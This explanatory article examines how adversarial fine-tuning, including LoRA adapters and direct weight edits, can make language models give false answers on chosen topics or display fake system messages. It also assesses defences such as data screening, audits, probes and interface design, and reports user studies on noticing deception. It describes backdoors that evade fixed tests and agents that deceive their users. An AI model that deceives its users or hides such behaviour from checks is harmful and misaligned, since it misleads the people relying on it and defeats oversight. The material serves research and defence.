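# How fine-tuning can make language models deceive users, and which safeguards detect it

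## What is adversarial fine-tuning, and where do safety filters stand in its way?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. Companies mostly use it for harmless purposes, such as teaching a model a house style, a fixed output format or the vocabulary of a trade. Adversarial fine-tuning uses the same procedure to make a model behave in ways its developer tried to prevent, such as misleading its users.

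Suppose a company puts a customised chatbot on its website that answers accurately on every subject except one, such as the safety record of a particular product, where it gives false answers in the same fluent tone. A visitor who tests it with a dozen questions will probably never ask about that subject. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) trained models to be inaccurate only on a chosen subject, because people would soon become suspicious of a model that was wrong about everything. They also note that users usually cannot trace what someone did to a model between its original release and its use in a web interface.

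The chatbot's false answers are deceptive output, which is false or misleading text that the trainer intended the model to produce. This definition depends on the intent of whoever chose the training data, not on whether the model intends to deceive.

### How training on examples changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies pairs, each made of a prompt and the answer the model should give. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for every position in the desired answer it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss adds up how improbable the model found the desired answers:

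L = − Σ log P(next token | prompt, earlier tokens)

The sum runs over every token of every answer in the dataset. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the same expression without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise. With natural logarithms, a token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.9, and about 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. Training repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the total. A false answer to which the original model gave a very low probability therefore starts with a high loss, which training reduces by making the answer more probable.

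No term in this expression represents whether an answer is true, so the arithmetic is the same for correct and false answers. In OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer determines what a good answer looks like through the dataset. Reinforcement fine-tuning, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes it, replaces the fixed answers with a grader that scores several sampled answers to each prompt. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

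Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and most people who fine-tune avoid it. A language model keeps most of its weights in large matrices. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, freezes each original matrix W and trains only a small correction to it, the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4096 rows and 4096 columns, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B has 4096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4096 columns, so the trainer adjusts 2 × 32,768 = 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the model is unchanged when training begins. Hu and colleagues reduced the file that stores one customised version of GPT-3, which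 has 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found that, even with such a narrow correction, LoRA with well-chosen settings did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA did worse when the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, and in some cases also when each training step used a large batch of examples. The company sells a training service that uses LoRA, so it has a commercial interest in this result, though Hu and colleagues had reported similar results on much older models. The adapter (the pair B and A) makes a defender's job harder because it is a small file that anyone can share separately from the model it modifies. But it also leaves the original weights intact, so a person who holds both can run the model with and without the adapter and compare the answers.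 That comparison is harder once someone has added BA into W and published only the sum.

### Who trains, who is misled, and what each side can see

The trainer may be a customer of a fine-tuning API, a service through which customers upload data and get back a customised model without seeing its weights. The provider sees far more than the attacker does, because it has the dataset, the original model and the tuned model, and runs the training itself. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defending such services, assumes that users may upload harmful data deliberately or by accident, so finding harmful examples in a dataset doesn't prove that the customer meant harm.

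With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change, the attacker controls the fine-tuning instead of the developer. In the threat model of *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which examines defences built into released weights, the attacker chooses the data, training objective, optimiser, learning rate and number of updates. The developer sees none of this, so any protection has to be in the weights when they are released.

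A third kind of trainer publishes an adapter on a sharing platform for others to download. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate form of access because the attacker needs no control over anyone else's training. The downloader can inspect the adapter's weights but has to trust the publisher's account of the training data, so the company that deploys the chatbot may be deceived along with its visitors. The company may also be deceived when an outsider secretly adds samples to a dataset it trains on. Li and colleagues call this the most common assumption in the literature.

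The balance between these routes is shifting. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. Google still offers fine-tuning for closed models, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available. Other services host training for open weights. The Decoder describes Tinker, from Thinking Machines, as a managed service that trains LoRA adapters on the company's own computers, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company's model Inkling is available both on Tinker and as a download. Such a service can screen uploads,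 but a customer it rejects can train the same weights elsewhere.

Most research on fine-tuning attacks is about harm to people other than the model's user. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025), for example, describes an attacker who fine-tunes a model and then queries it himself to get help that the original would have refused. In deceptive fine-tuning, the attacker and the user are different people, and the user has asked for nothing forbidden. The defender has to find ordinary-looking answers that are wrong, which are harder to spot than instructions for a weapon.

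The attacker does have to keep the model fluent and useful. *A Few Steps Further* counts an attack as failed otherwise, and this standard matters somewhat more for deception, because obvious mistakes elsewhere would make users suspicious of the chatbot.

### How this differs from prompted lies, injected instructions and mistakes

An operator can also get false answers without any training, by putting an instruction to deceive in the system prompt, the standing text that the application sends to the model before the user's question. Vaugrante and colleagues tried this on models from 2024, with trivia, translation and arithmetic. GPT-4o misled in 53% of cases and OpenAI's o1 in 70.53%, though o1 systematically refused when the same instruction came in the user's message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused or announced that it was about to deceive. Prompting is easier than training, but a provider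 can read the instruction in every request, and the deception stops when the instruction is removed. A fine-tuned model needs no such instruction, so requests to it look like any others.

Prompt injection also works through text. Someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and the model follows them when it reads that text for a user. The model's weights don't change, and a new conversation without the text is unaffected. Li and colleagues' survey covers only attacks that change the weights, so it excludes both kinds of attack.

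Honest errors are harder to separate from deception, because language models also get facts wrong without being trained to. Vaugrante and colleagues therefore counted an answer as deceptive only if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. On average, 97.4% of test questions met this condition. It shows that the training changed the answer, but not that anyone intended the change, since careless fine-tuning can also damage a model's knowledge. Comparing the results with topics the trainer left alone helps, because general damage should show up there too.

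### Where a defender can act

A safety filter is a classifier that blocks or flags training data, prompts or outputs according to their content. Filters can check training data when it is uploaded, and the finished model's outputs during testing and in use. Other defences act on the training run or inspect the model's internals.

OpenAI automatically screens uploaded training files for reinforcement fine-tuning before a job can run. This sort of screening catches openly harmful examples, but it does much worse when each example is harmless alone and the set as a whole teaches the model something harmful. Egler and colleagues assembled eight such attacks, and basic content moderation of the datasets could not detect them.

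**The training run.** A provider that runs the training can add safe examples, drop suspicious ones or limit how far the model moves from its original behaviour. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes one such method, distinguishes these defences from hardening the model before customer data arrive and from repairing its weights after training. A developer that releases the model's weights can use only advance hardening. Li and colleagues divide defences into similar phases, and in their tests, defences from one phase rarely held against attacks from another.

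After a fine-tuning job ends, OpenAI tests the model before release in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, illicit advice and propaganda. It blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. None of the categories covers factual falsehood, so a chatbot that misstates one product's safety record could plausibly pass them all. OpenAI also advises customers to run their own evaluations, which is sensible but wouldn't stop a dishonest customer.

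A fixed test can also miss a backdoor, which is trained behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, such as a phrase or a topic. If the test never includes that condition, the model looks normal. An audit is more flexible. A human or automated investigator examines the tuned model and often its training data, follows up on whatever looks odd, and decides whether to release the model.

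A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple classifier that reads them, for instance to estimate whether the model is lying. Using a probe requires access to the running model's internals, which a provider has but a website visitor doesn't.

Once the model is in use, a filter can check each answer before the user sees it, and users can check answers themselves. Both need an independent source for the truth. Li and colleagues observe that checking only the final text is the cheapest method to deploy and typically the weakest.

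Who holds these positions depends on who did the training:

| Point of defence | Customer of a fine-tuning API | Holder of open weights | Publisher of an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider can screen it | Nobody but the trainer sees it | Nobody but the publisher sees it, unless the publisher shares it |
| Training run | Provider controls it | Developer can only harden the model beforehand | Developer can only harden the model beforehand |
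| Finished model | Provider can test and block it | A host or buyer can test it, if there is one | Sharing platform or downloader can test it |
| Activations | Provider can read them | Whoever runs the model can read them, often the attacker | Downloader can read them |
| Outputs | Provider, deploying company and users | Host, if any, and users | Downloader and users |

The middle column is the most worrying. If the company that trained the model also runs it, the user may be the only other party, with only the text to judge by.

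### How to read a detector's results

Most of these defences produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. For example, four malicious models might have risk scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless ones might have scores of 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1. With a threshold of 8, the detector flags two malicious models and no harmless ones, so the detection rate is 50% and the false positive rate is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 6 flags three malicious models and one harmless one, which raises the rates to 75% and 20%. With a threshold of 3, the rates are 100% and 40%.

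AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all such thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the malicious model scores higher in 17 of them, which gives 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

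A detector can have a good AUROC and still miss many attacks at low false positive rates. Egler and colleagues had an automated auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4, give risk scores in 160 audits of maliciously tuned models and 100 audits of harmless ones. With every tool available, it reached an AUROC of 0.811 and detected 56.2% of the malicious cases at a 1% false positive rate. A version with fewer tools had a higher AUROC, 0.865, but detected only 47.7% at that rate. When no false positives were allowed, the full set of tools detected 6.2% and the smaller set 45.3%. With 100 harmless audits, a 1% false positive rate is a single false alarm, so these differences depend on very few cases. None of the eight attacks trained a model to give false answers on a chosen topic, so the figures may not apply to that kind of attack.

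The false positive rate matters a lot because most customers are honest. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, 10 of them malicious. A detector with a 56% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 6 of the malicious jobs, along with about 100 harmless ones. If the provider blocked every flagged job, it would turn away roughly 18 honest customers for each attacker it stopped.

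## What false content has fine-tuning been shown to produce?

Fine-tuning can make a model give false answers on one subject while its answers on other subjects stay almost as accurate as before. The most direct evidence comes from Vaugrante and colleagues, who tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which OpenAI and Google offered for customisation at the time. Newer models have since replaced these 2024 models, so the results may not hold for the models that customers can tune now.

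### False answers on a chosen topic

The researchers picked five subjects of general knowledge: geography, history, science, music and film. For each subject, they tuned a version of each model to mislead on that subject and answer correctly on the other four, which gave 20 tuned models. They then asked each tuned model 100 test questions per subject. GPT-4o wrote the questions, each with a short and unambiguous answer, and the researchers checked them by hand. They kept the test questions out of the training data, so a tuned model that answered falsely was applying something it had learned about the subject as a whole rather than repeating a memorised answer.

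To score the answers, the researchers compared each one with the correct answer using text-matching rules, and GPT-4o judged the cases that the rules couldn't settle. The deception rate is then a simple fraction:

deception rate = (questions the original model got right and the tuned model got wrong) ÷ (questions the original model got right)

Suppose the original model answers 97 of 100 geography questions correctly, and the tuned model gets 63 of those 97 wrong. The rate is 63/97, or about 65%. The three questions that the original model missed drop out, whatever the tuned model answers. The averages over the five subjects were as follows, with the gap between the two rates added:

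| Model | False answers on the target topic | False answers on other topics | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.80% | 4.64% | 87.16 |
| GPT-4o | 64.72% | 2.98% | 61.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.15% | 4.94% | 53.21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 45.31% | 4.38% | 40.93 |

For GPT-4o, these rates correspond to roughly 315 false answers to about 490 questions on the target topics, compared with roughly 60 false answers to about 1,950 questions on other topics. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, and the researchers found a statistically significant increase for every model and every topic.

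The gap is more informative than the first column alone. The original model's rate is zero by construction, because only questions it answered correctly count. But a model that was right once by luck may be wrong the next time, even without training to mislead. The rates of 3% to 5% on other topics include these chance errors and any damage the training did to the model's general knowledge. Neither can explain a rate of 45% or more on the target topic.

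The smaller OpenAI model gave more false answers than the larger one, while Google's models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers used different training settings for different models, so the table is not a reliable ranking of which models are easiest to train to give false answers. They also say they didn't optimise these settings, so higher rates might be possible for any of the four.

Even the most affected model sometimes told the truth on its target topic, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so more than half the time. If each question is treated as an independent draw, a user who knows the answers and asks three questions on the target topic has about a 96% chance of seeing at least one false answer from the tuned GPT-4o, and about an 84% chance with Gemini 1.5 Flash. A dozen questions on other topics would reveal an error from GPT-4o only about 30% of the time, and that error would look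 like an ordinary mistake. This sort of deception is therefore easy to find for a tester who guesses the right topic and can check the answers, but to anyone else the model looks slightly unreliable at worst.

### From trivia to medicine and politics

In the first version of their paper, Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only neutral subjects, such as film, where a wrong answer harms few people. They argued that the same method would work for conspiracy theories or for polarised topics such as vaccination and climate change. In their June 2025 revision, they report that targeted deception is also effective in high-stakes domains and on ideologically charged subjects. The journal version, *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* (Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues, 2026), repeats this finding and puts more emphasis on the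 accurate answers, because these keep the user's trust. Both later versions also find that deceptive fine-tuning makes toxic content more likely.

This is a significant extension because people who ask a chatbot about a high-stakes matter often don't know the answer, which makes them less likely to notice a false one. Ideological subjects are harder to study because the deception rate requires questions with an agreed correct answer, such as when a country legalised abortion rather than whether it should have. A model could also slant an answer without stating anything false, for instance by mentioning only the studies that favour one side. The deception rate would not capture this, and somebody with a political agenda may well prefer slanting answers to stating falsehoods.

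An earlier demonstration in medicine used a more targeted technique. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, altered just over 1% of a model's weights to replace specific biomedical facts with false ones. They tested the method on 1,025 incorrect biomedical facts. The falsehoods appeared in the models' answers, while performance on other biomedical tasks held up.

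Changing chosen weights directly differs from topic-selective training in who can do it and how narrow the false content can be. It requires access to the weights, so it is available to someone who holds an open-weight model but not to an ordinary customer of a fine-tuning API. Vaugrante and colleagues describe their own approach as simpler, faster and cheaper than manipulating weights. Direct changes can also be harder to detect because they can target a single fact. A tester who asks about the right subject will soon notice a model that is wrong about most of it. If only one fact about one drug is false, the tester has to ask about that drug, and good scores on a general medical exam are almost no help in determining whether the model contains such a falsehood.

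Training can also make a model less truthful when nobody has asked for falsehoods. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models, some of which had extra training to be persuasive. They measured how far people's views moved and checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more so. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to reduce factual accuracy.

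Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain in persuasion largely to the models' ability to produce a lot of relevant information quickly. Accuracy might suffer because training a model to change minds can lead it to supply more facts and figures, and if the training signal doesn't penalize errors, the extra claims can be less accurate than the ones it would have made anyway. The experiment doesn't establish that the false claims were what persuaded people, since an accurate version of the same argument might have worked as well.

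Strictly speaking, these false claims don't count as deceptive output because they are an unintended by-product. That distinction matters little to users but more to investigators, because a trainer who wants a persuasive political chatbot may end up with a misleading one without putting any false statements in the training data. Checking the dataset for false statements would then not reveal the problem.

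### Whether a falsehood survives a longer conversation

The trivia experiment scored one answer at a time, but chatbot users ask follow-up questions. A user who gets a false date and then a different date two messages later has reason to doubt both. Vaugrante and colleagues examined consistency across messages only in their study of prompted deception, which used models without deceptive fine-tuning.

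The test used 600 items, divided equally between trivia, translation and mathematics. As before, only items that the model could answer correctly without the instruction counted. When the first answer was false, the researchers gave the model an unrelated task and then returned to the original item. For trivia, they paraphrased the original question. For translation and mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a follow-up that built on the false answer, so the model had to work backwards from that answer to keep up the deception. If the second answer was also false, the researchers checked whether it was consistent with the first.

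The results differ enormously from one model to another. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of all eligible questions on which the model gave a false answer and then stuck to it:

| Model and place of the instruction | False first answers | False again at follow-up | Consistent with the first answer | Consistent falsehoods, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
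| o1, system prompt | 383 of 543 | 349 | 263 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 309 of 583 | 226 | 198 | 34% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 244 of 583 | 198 | 173 | 30% |
| o1-preview, user's message | 178 of 571 | 83 | 50 | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, system prompt | 543 of 553 | 46 | 24 | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, system prompt | 463 of 580 | 34 | 16 | 3% |

The paper's headline result for GPT-4o is that up to 87.61% of its deceptive follow-up answers were consistent with what it had said first. This figure excludes conversations in which the model didn't deceive at the start or returned to the truth at the follow-up. Counting all eligible questions lowers it to 34%. These exclusions matter because Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the instruction to deceive more readily than GPT-4o did, but then mostly answered correctly when the subject came up again.

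Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the weaker results may come from a limited ability to reason in several steps. To stay consistent, a model had to recall the instruction and rework its earlier false answer into a new one. This explanation is plausible for Llama and Gemini but fits o1-preview less well, since that model was built for multi-step reasoning. With the instruction in the user's message, o1-preview deceived again at the follow-up in only 47% of cases, compared with 81% for GPT-4o. Its safety training may have taken effect again, or the intervening task may have weakened the effect of an instruction that was now further back in the conversation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

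There are good reasons not to apply these figures to fine-tuned models. Fine-tuned models could be more persistent than prompted ones, because the change is in their weights and affects every message, while a prompted instruction may have less effect as the conversation goes on. However, the models in the trivia experiment learned from single questions and answers, which did not train them to stay consistent across several answers. If the tuned GPT-4o answered a question and its paraphrase independently, at its average rate of 64.72% wrong answers, it would be wrong both times in about 42% of cases, and the two wrong answers might still contradict each other. In a real conversation, the model would also see its earlier answer, which could make it more likely to repeat the falsehood or to correct it.

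In 2025, Vaugrante and colleagues left the consistency of fine-tuned models to further work, and they still describe the multi-turn results as mixed in the journal version. A direct test would be fairly easy, because it only requires asking the models from the trivia experiment the same follow-up questions. The evidence so far supports the claim that fine-tuning can produce isolated false answers on a chosen subject, but it doesn't show that the resulting model can maintain those answers when a user keeps questioning them.

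### When does a wrong answer count as a deceptive one?

The trivia experiment can't show whether a tuned model that answered wrongly still had the right answer or had lost it in training. When a question has many possible answers, a model will be wrong nearly every time whether it has lost the right answer or is avoiding it.

Questions with two options would help test whether a model has lost its knowledge of geography. If it has, it must guess, and should be right about half the time. If it is right on only 10 of 100 questions, it must still distinguish correct options from incorrect ones, because guessing would almost never produce a score that low. Psychologists use the same logic to detect people who feign memory loss. A score far below chance would show that the model retains the information, but not whether it intends anything.

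Other researchers try to establish what a model believes first and then look for statements that contradict it. They do this because a more accurate model isn't necessarily more honest. It may score well on a test of facts because it knows more, yet be no less inclined to say things it has reason to think false. Live Science's *AI models will lie to you to achieve their goals* reports this point from the team behind MASK, an honesty benchmark. In a procedure that Anthropic described on its Alignment Science Blog, a model first states what it believes. The researchers then pressure it, for example with a role-play or a threat, and compare its new answer with the old one. Finally, they ask whether it is sure, to see if it stands by the new answer.

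This is a better definition of lying than the one in the trivia experiment, because both statements come from the same model. But it would work badly on a model tuned to deceive. If a chatbot had been trained to call an unsafe product safe, it would give that answer whether it was asked neutrally for its belief, pressured, or challenged. The procedure would find no contradiction and would classify the chatbot as honest but mistaken. Comparing the chatbot with the original model, as Vaugrante and colleagues did, would reveal the change, but many users and deploying companies don't have the original model or don't know which one it was.

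The comparison is also harder because models can be inconsistent without being trained to be. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 leading models on harmless prompts that didn't ask them to deceive. It scored each model's bias towards a hidden objective and, separately, the inconsistency between its internal belief and its expressed answer. For most models, both scores rose as the tasks became more difficult, and greater capability didn't always lower them. Easy trivia largely avoids this problem, since the original models answered nearly all of the questions correctly. In law or medicine, the original model would miss more questions, and more of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. Some of what looked like trained deception would then be ordinary unreliability, so a fair study would have to compare target and control questions of the same difficulty.

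A false answer that the trainer intended is deceptive output, whether the training suppressed the true answer or erased it from the model. A probe that detects conflicts between a model's output and the information stored in the model can work only if the true answer is still stored.

The trivia experiment also offers very little evidence about whether users would be deceived. Vaugrante and colleagues concede that training made their models answer tersely, which might undermine the deception in real use. A chatbot that normally writes friendly paragraphs would look odd if it began to answer in two or three words, and such short answers give readers no reasoning or sources to judge. The researchers say that someone would still have to work out how to preserve a model's usual length and manner, and that doing so would increase the risk.

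They also concede that they didn't assess whether the false answers were believable, beyond reading them and finding them potentially misleading. One remedy they propose is to compare the embeddings of true and false answers. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so similar lists indicate related meanings. This would separate related wrong answers from absurd ones, since the wrong composer is closer in meaning to the right one than a type of cheese is. But similarity seems a weak measure of whether someone would believe a false answer, because that depends on what the person knows, how much the answer matters to them and whether they have a reason to check, and the embedding contains none of this.

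Measuring the effect on people directly is more expensive but more convincing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a way to do this, using Gemini 3 Pro as a case study. It separately measures process (how often a model uses manipulative cues under different conditions) and outcome (changes in people's attitudes and behaviour). It also covers different countries and high-stakes domains. Separating the two measures is useful because a model could use many manipulative cues and convince nobody, or change minds with a plain false statement that contains none. To test deceptive fine-tuning in this way, researchers would give one group the original model and another the tuned one, without telling them which they had, and record what each group believed before and afterwards.

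## Can a model pass off its own text as a system message, and do users notice?

A chat model can produce text that looks like a notice from the application, because nothing in its output records who wrote which words. How often users would notice is much less certain. No published controlled experiment appears to have fine-tuned a model to produce false system messages and measured the effect on users. The nearest evidence comes from a malware campaign and experiments with other kinds of deceptive chatbots. This evidence suggests that many people would miss a false notice, and that some would act on one even if they doubted it.

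### One stream of text

Before a chat model answers, the application joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers into one sequence of tokens. Control tokens, which are reserved markers in the model's vocabulary, show where each part begins and who it is from. The model continues this sequence token by token until it produces the control token that ends its turn.

Each part of the text that a model reads is labelled with its author, but the model's answer is a single run of text. The application converts the answer's tokens into characters, interprets any formatting and displays the result. A genuine notice, such as one saying that the user has reached a usage limit, usually comes from ordinary program code, not the model. The user sees only the finished screen, so if the designers show both kinds of text in the same column and typeface, the user has little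 besides the wording to tell them apart.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to write fake system messages the same way it teaches false answers, and a backdoor can hide these messages from testers.

A false system message comes from the model and targets the user, whereas forged instructions, as in prompt injection, target the model. Separating trusted from untrusted text in the model's input helps against forged instructions, but it doesn't stop the model from writing a false system message that it learned to produce in training.

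*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which an attacker compromises an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, and the agent then misleads the person who delegated the work. For instance, a hidden note in a résumé can bias the candidate ranking that a hiring agent gives to a manager.

### What a false notice gets the user to do

A false outage notice makes users abandon what they were doing or sends them elsewhere, such as to a site the attacker controls. It is easy to believe because real outages happen often, but users can check it fairly easily by trying the service on another device or looking up the operator's status page.

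A chatbot can make users less careful by falsely assuring them that something is safe, for example by claiming that an automatic check has approved a file or an answer. This is probably the hardest kind of notice to counter, because it needs no link and no action from users, who often can't tell whether any check took place. Such an assurance doesn't prove that the model was maliciously trained. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) examines agents that deceive their own users while doing simple reading, writing and search tasks under constraints, and treats this as an inherent failure of such agents rather than the product of an attack.

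A fake request to verify an account is an attempt to steal passwords, security codes or personal details. It resembles a phishing email, but it appears inside a service the user chose to open, perhaps halfway through a useful conversation. The harm can spread beyond the chatbot because stolen login details may work on other services.

### The fake outage page of 2026

*LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026), a report for the browser security company Push Security, describes a campaign that placed a fake outage notice on OpenAI's own domain. The attackers created the notice with a ChatGPT feature that displays code as a finished page, then published it through a shared link. Search advertisements brought visitors to the page, which offered a desktop app. The download button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another site, where the supposed app was malware. Azerbaijan's government computer emergency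 team described the same campaign in *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026).

eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* points out that the attackers didn't break into OpenAI's systems. They also didn't fine-tune a model, so the campaign isn't evidence of what a tuned model can do. It does show that attackers can make text from an ordinary account look like a notice from the operator, and that they consider this worth paying to advertise.

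In earlier versions of the scheme, attackers shared chatbot conversations that told readers to paste a command into their computer's terminal, which some readers might have found suspicious. The outage page contained nothing so odd, and its address was genuine, so checking the address would have reassured a cautious visitor. The remaining clue was a pair of buttons above the notice, one of which revealed the code behind it, but visitors would have had to know that a real outage page has no such buttons.

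Push Security detected the campaign at several of its customers. Maharaj doesn't say how many people saw the page, downloaded the file or became suspicious, so we can't tell from this campaign what share of users noticed the deception. Push Security sells protection against this sort of attack, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

### How often people notice a deceptive chatbot

The experiment closest in method used a fine-tuned model, though the model presented its bad advice as its own, not as a system message. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people to secure a work laptop with help from a chatbot. None were security professionals, and all believed they were testing a new product. A version of Llama 3.2 tuned on sound advice helped them with the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers switched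 to a version tuned to give harmful advice, such as turning off the screen lock.

Eight participants followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval for the share who followed all of it is about 27% to 79%. The result mainly shows that such compliance isn't rare.

By the researchers' classification, participants trusted the sound chatbot in 34 of 42 cases and the harmful one in only 11 of 28. Some acted on advice they distrusted. One participant, who had never configured a firewall, followed the instructions despite having little confidence in them. Participants were more suspicious of advice on familiar topics. Five of six distrusted the advice on screen locks, compared with two of six for antivirus software.

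The set-up probably increased compliance, because participants had no internet access to check the advice and had already completed three tasks with a reliable chatbot. Users might also be less likely to question a false system message than bad advice, since many know that chatbots make mistakes but have no particular reason to doubt an outage notice. This is a guess, and testing it would require an experiment with false notices.

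Li, Dai and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 303 participants and no fine-tuning. Each person used compromised agents to complete three tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and saw one of three kinds of warning. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Rate of noticing |
|---|---|
| Disclaimer shown once at the start | 8.6% |
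| Reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| Alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |

The paper presents these rates as shares of participants, but it also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack, which is impossible if no group's rate was above 25%. The rates therefore probably refer to tasks, and a person's chance of noticing at least one of three attacks is higher than the headline 8.6% suggests. The paper also gives two sets of group sizes, roughly 100 each in the text and 183, 60 and 60 in the tables, so the differences between warnings are less reliable than they look. Every agent was compromised, so the study can't show how many people would have found something odd about a normal one.

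Technical knowledge didn't help. With the single disclaimer, professionals noticed 6.8% of the time and other users 9.6%, a difference that could be chance. Ease of checking seems to have mattered more. From the weakest warning to the strongest, the rate of noticing rose from 9.8% to 50% for a web search task but only from 9.3% to 15% for the email task. If that pattern holds, warnings should help more against a false outage than against a false safety assurance, which is harder to check.

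The best evidence on requests for personal details is a randomised trial with 502 participants. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, built 12 chatbots by combining three open-weight models with four system prompts. One prompt was harmless. The other three made the chatbot ask for information directly, after giving useful help, or while offering sympathy and sharing stories.

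All three malicious prompts drew out significantly more information than the harmless one. The choice of prompt accounted for about 44% of the variation in participants' rank by amount disclosed. More than 90% of people who talked to a malicious chatbot revealed something, compared with 24% of people who received a voluntary web form in a separate comparison.

Participants did resist when the questioning was obvious. The researchers confirmed 40 cases of people giving false details, either by checking answers against the recruitment platform's records or by spotting answers that were clearly made up. The two blunter approaches accounted for 33 of these cases and the sympathetic one for only four. The sympathetic chatbots obtained less information than the blunt ones, but participants trusted them about as much as they trusted the harmless ones. A false verification request would differ from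 these chatbots' questions because it would claim the operator's authority and probably ask for something more sensitive than the age, hobbies and country that people most often revealed.

A notice may also be more convincing if it gives a reason. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 people rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected for quality.

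A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or a little over 40% each. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also covers trivia statements and so reports 1,192 participants.

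Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. That comparison was not preregistered, and the difference may partly reflect the rating scale, since people who already lean towards the truth have less room to shift their ratings when an honest explanation agrees with them. Participants were also judging headlines with an AI presented as a fact-checker, which is quite different from deciding whether to believe a notice about their own account.

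### What the interface can and can't prevent

Designers can reserve a part of the screen that the model's text never reaches and show genuine notices only there. Similarly, a web page can draw a fake address bar inside itself but can't change the browser's real one. Users can then rely on a notice's position to tell whether it is genuine, provided they know the rule. But they also have to notice when a message is in the wrong place, and people overlook even genuine warnings. In the study by Li, Dai and colleagues, only 24% of users noticed the disclaimer at the start. A voice assistant or a text-message service has no separate area to reserve.

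An application can also remove control tokens and active markup from the model's answers before displaying or storing them. Removing control tokens, and text that imitates them, prevents later software from mistaking part of an answer for a new system message. Removing active markup prevents the answer from drawing its own buttons, forms or page layouts. Neither step removes a false notice written in plain sentences. Some products display working pages on purpose, as ChatGPT did in the outage campaign, and would lose this useful feature if they removed active markup. They could instead put such pages inside a conspicuous frame that names the author.

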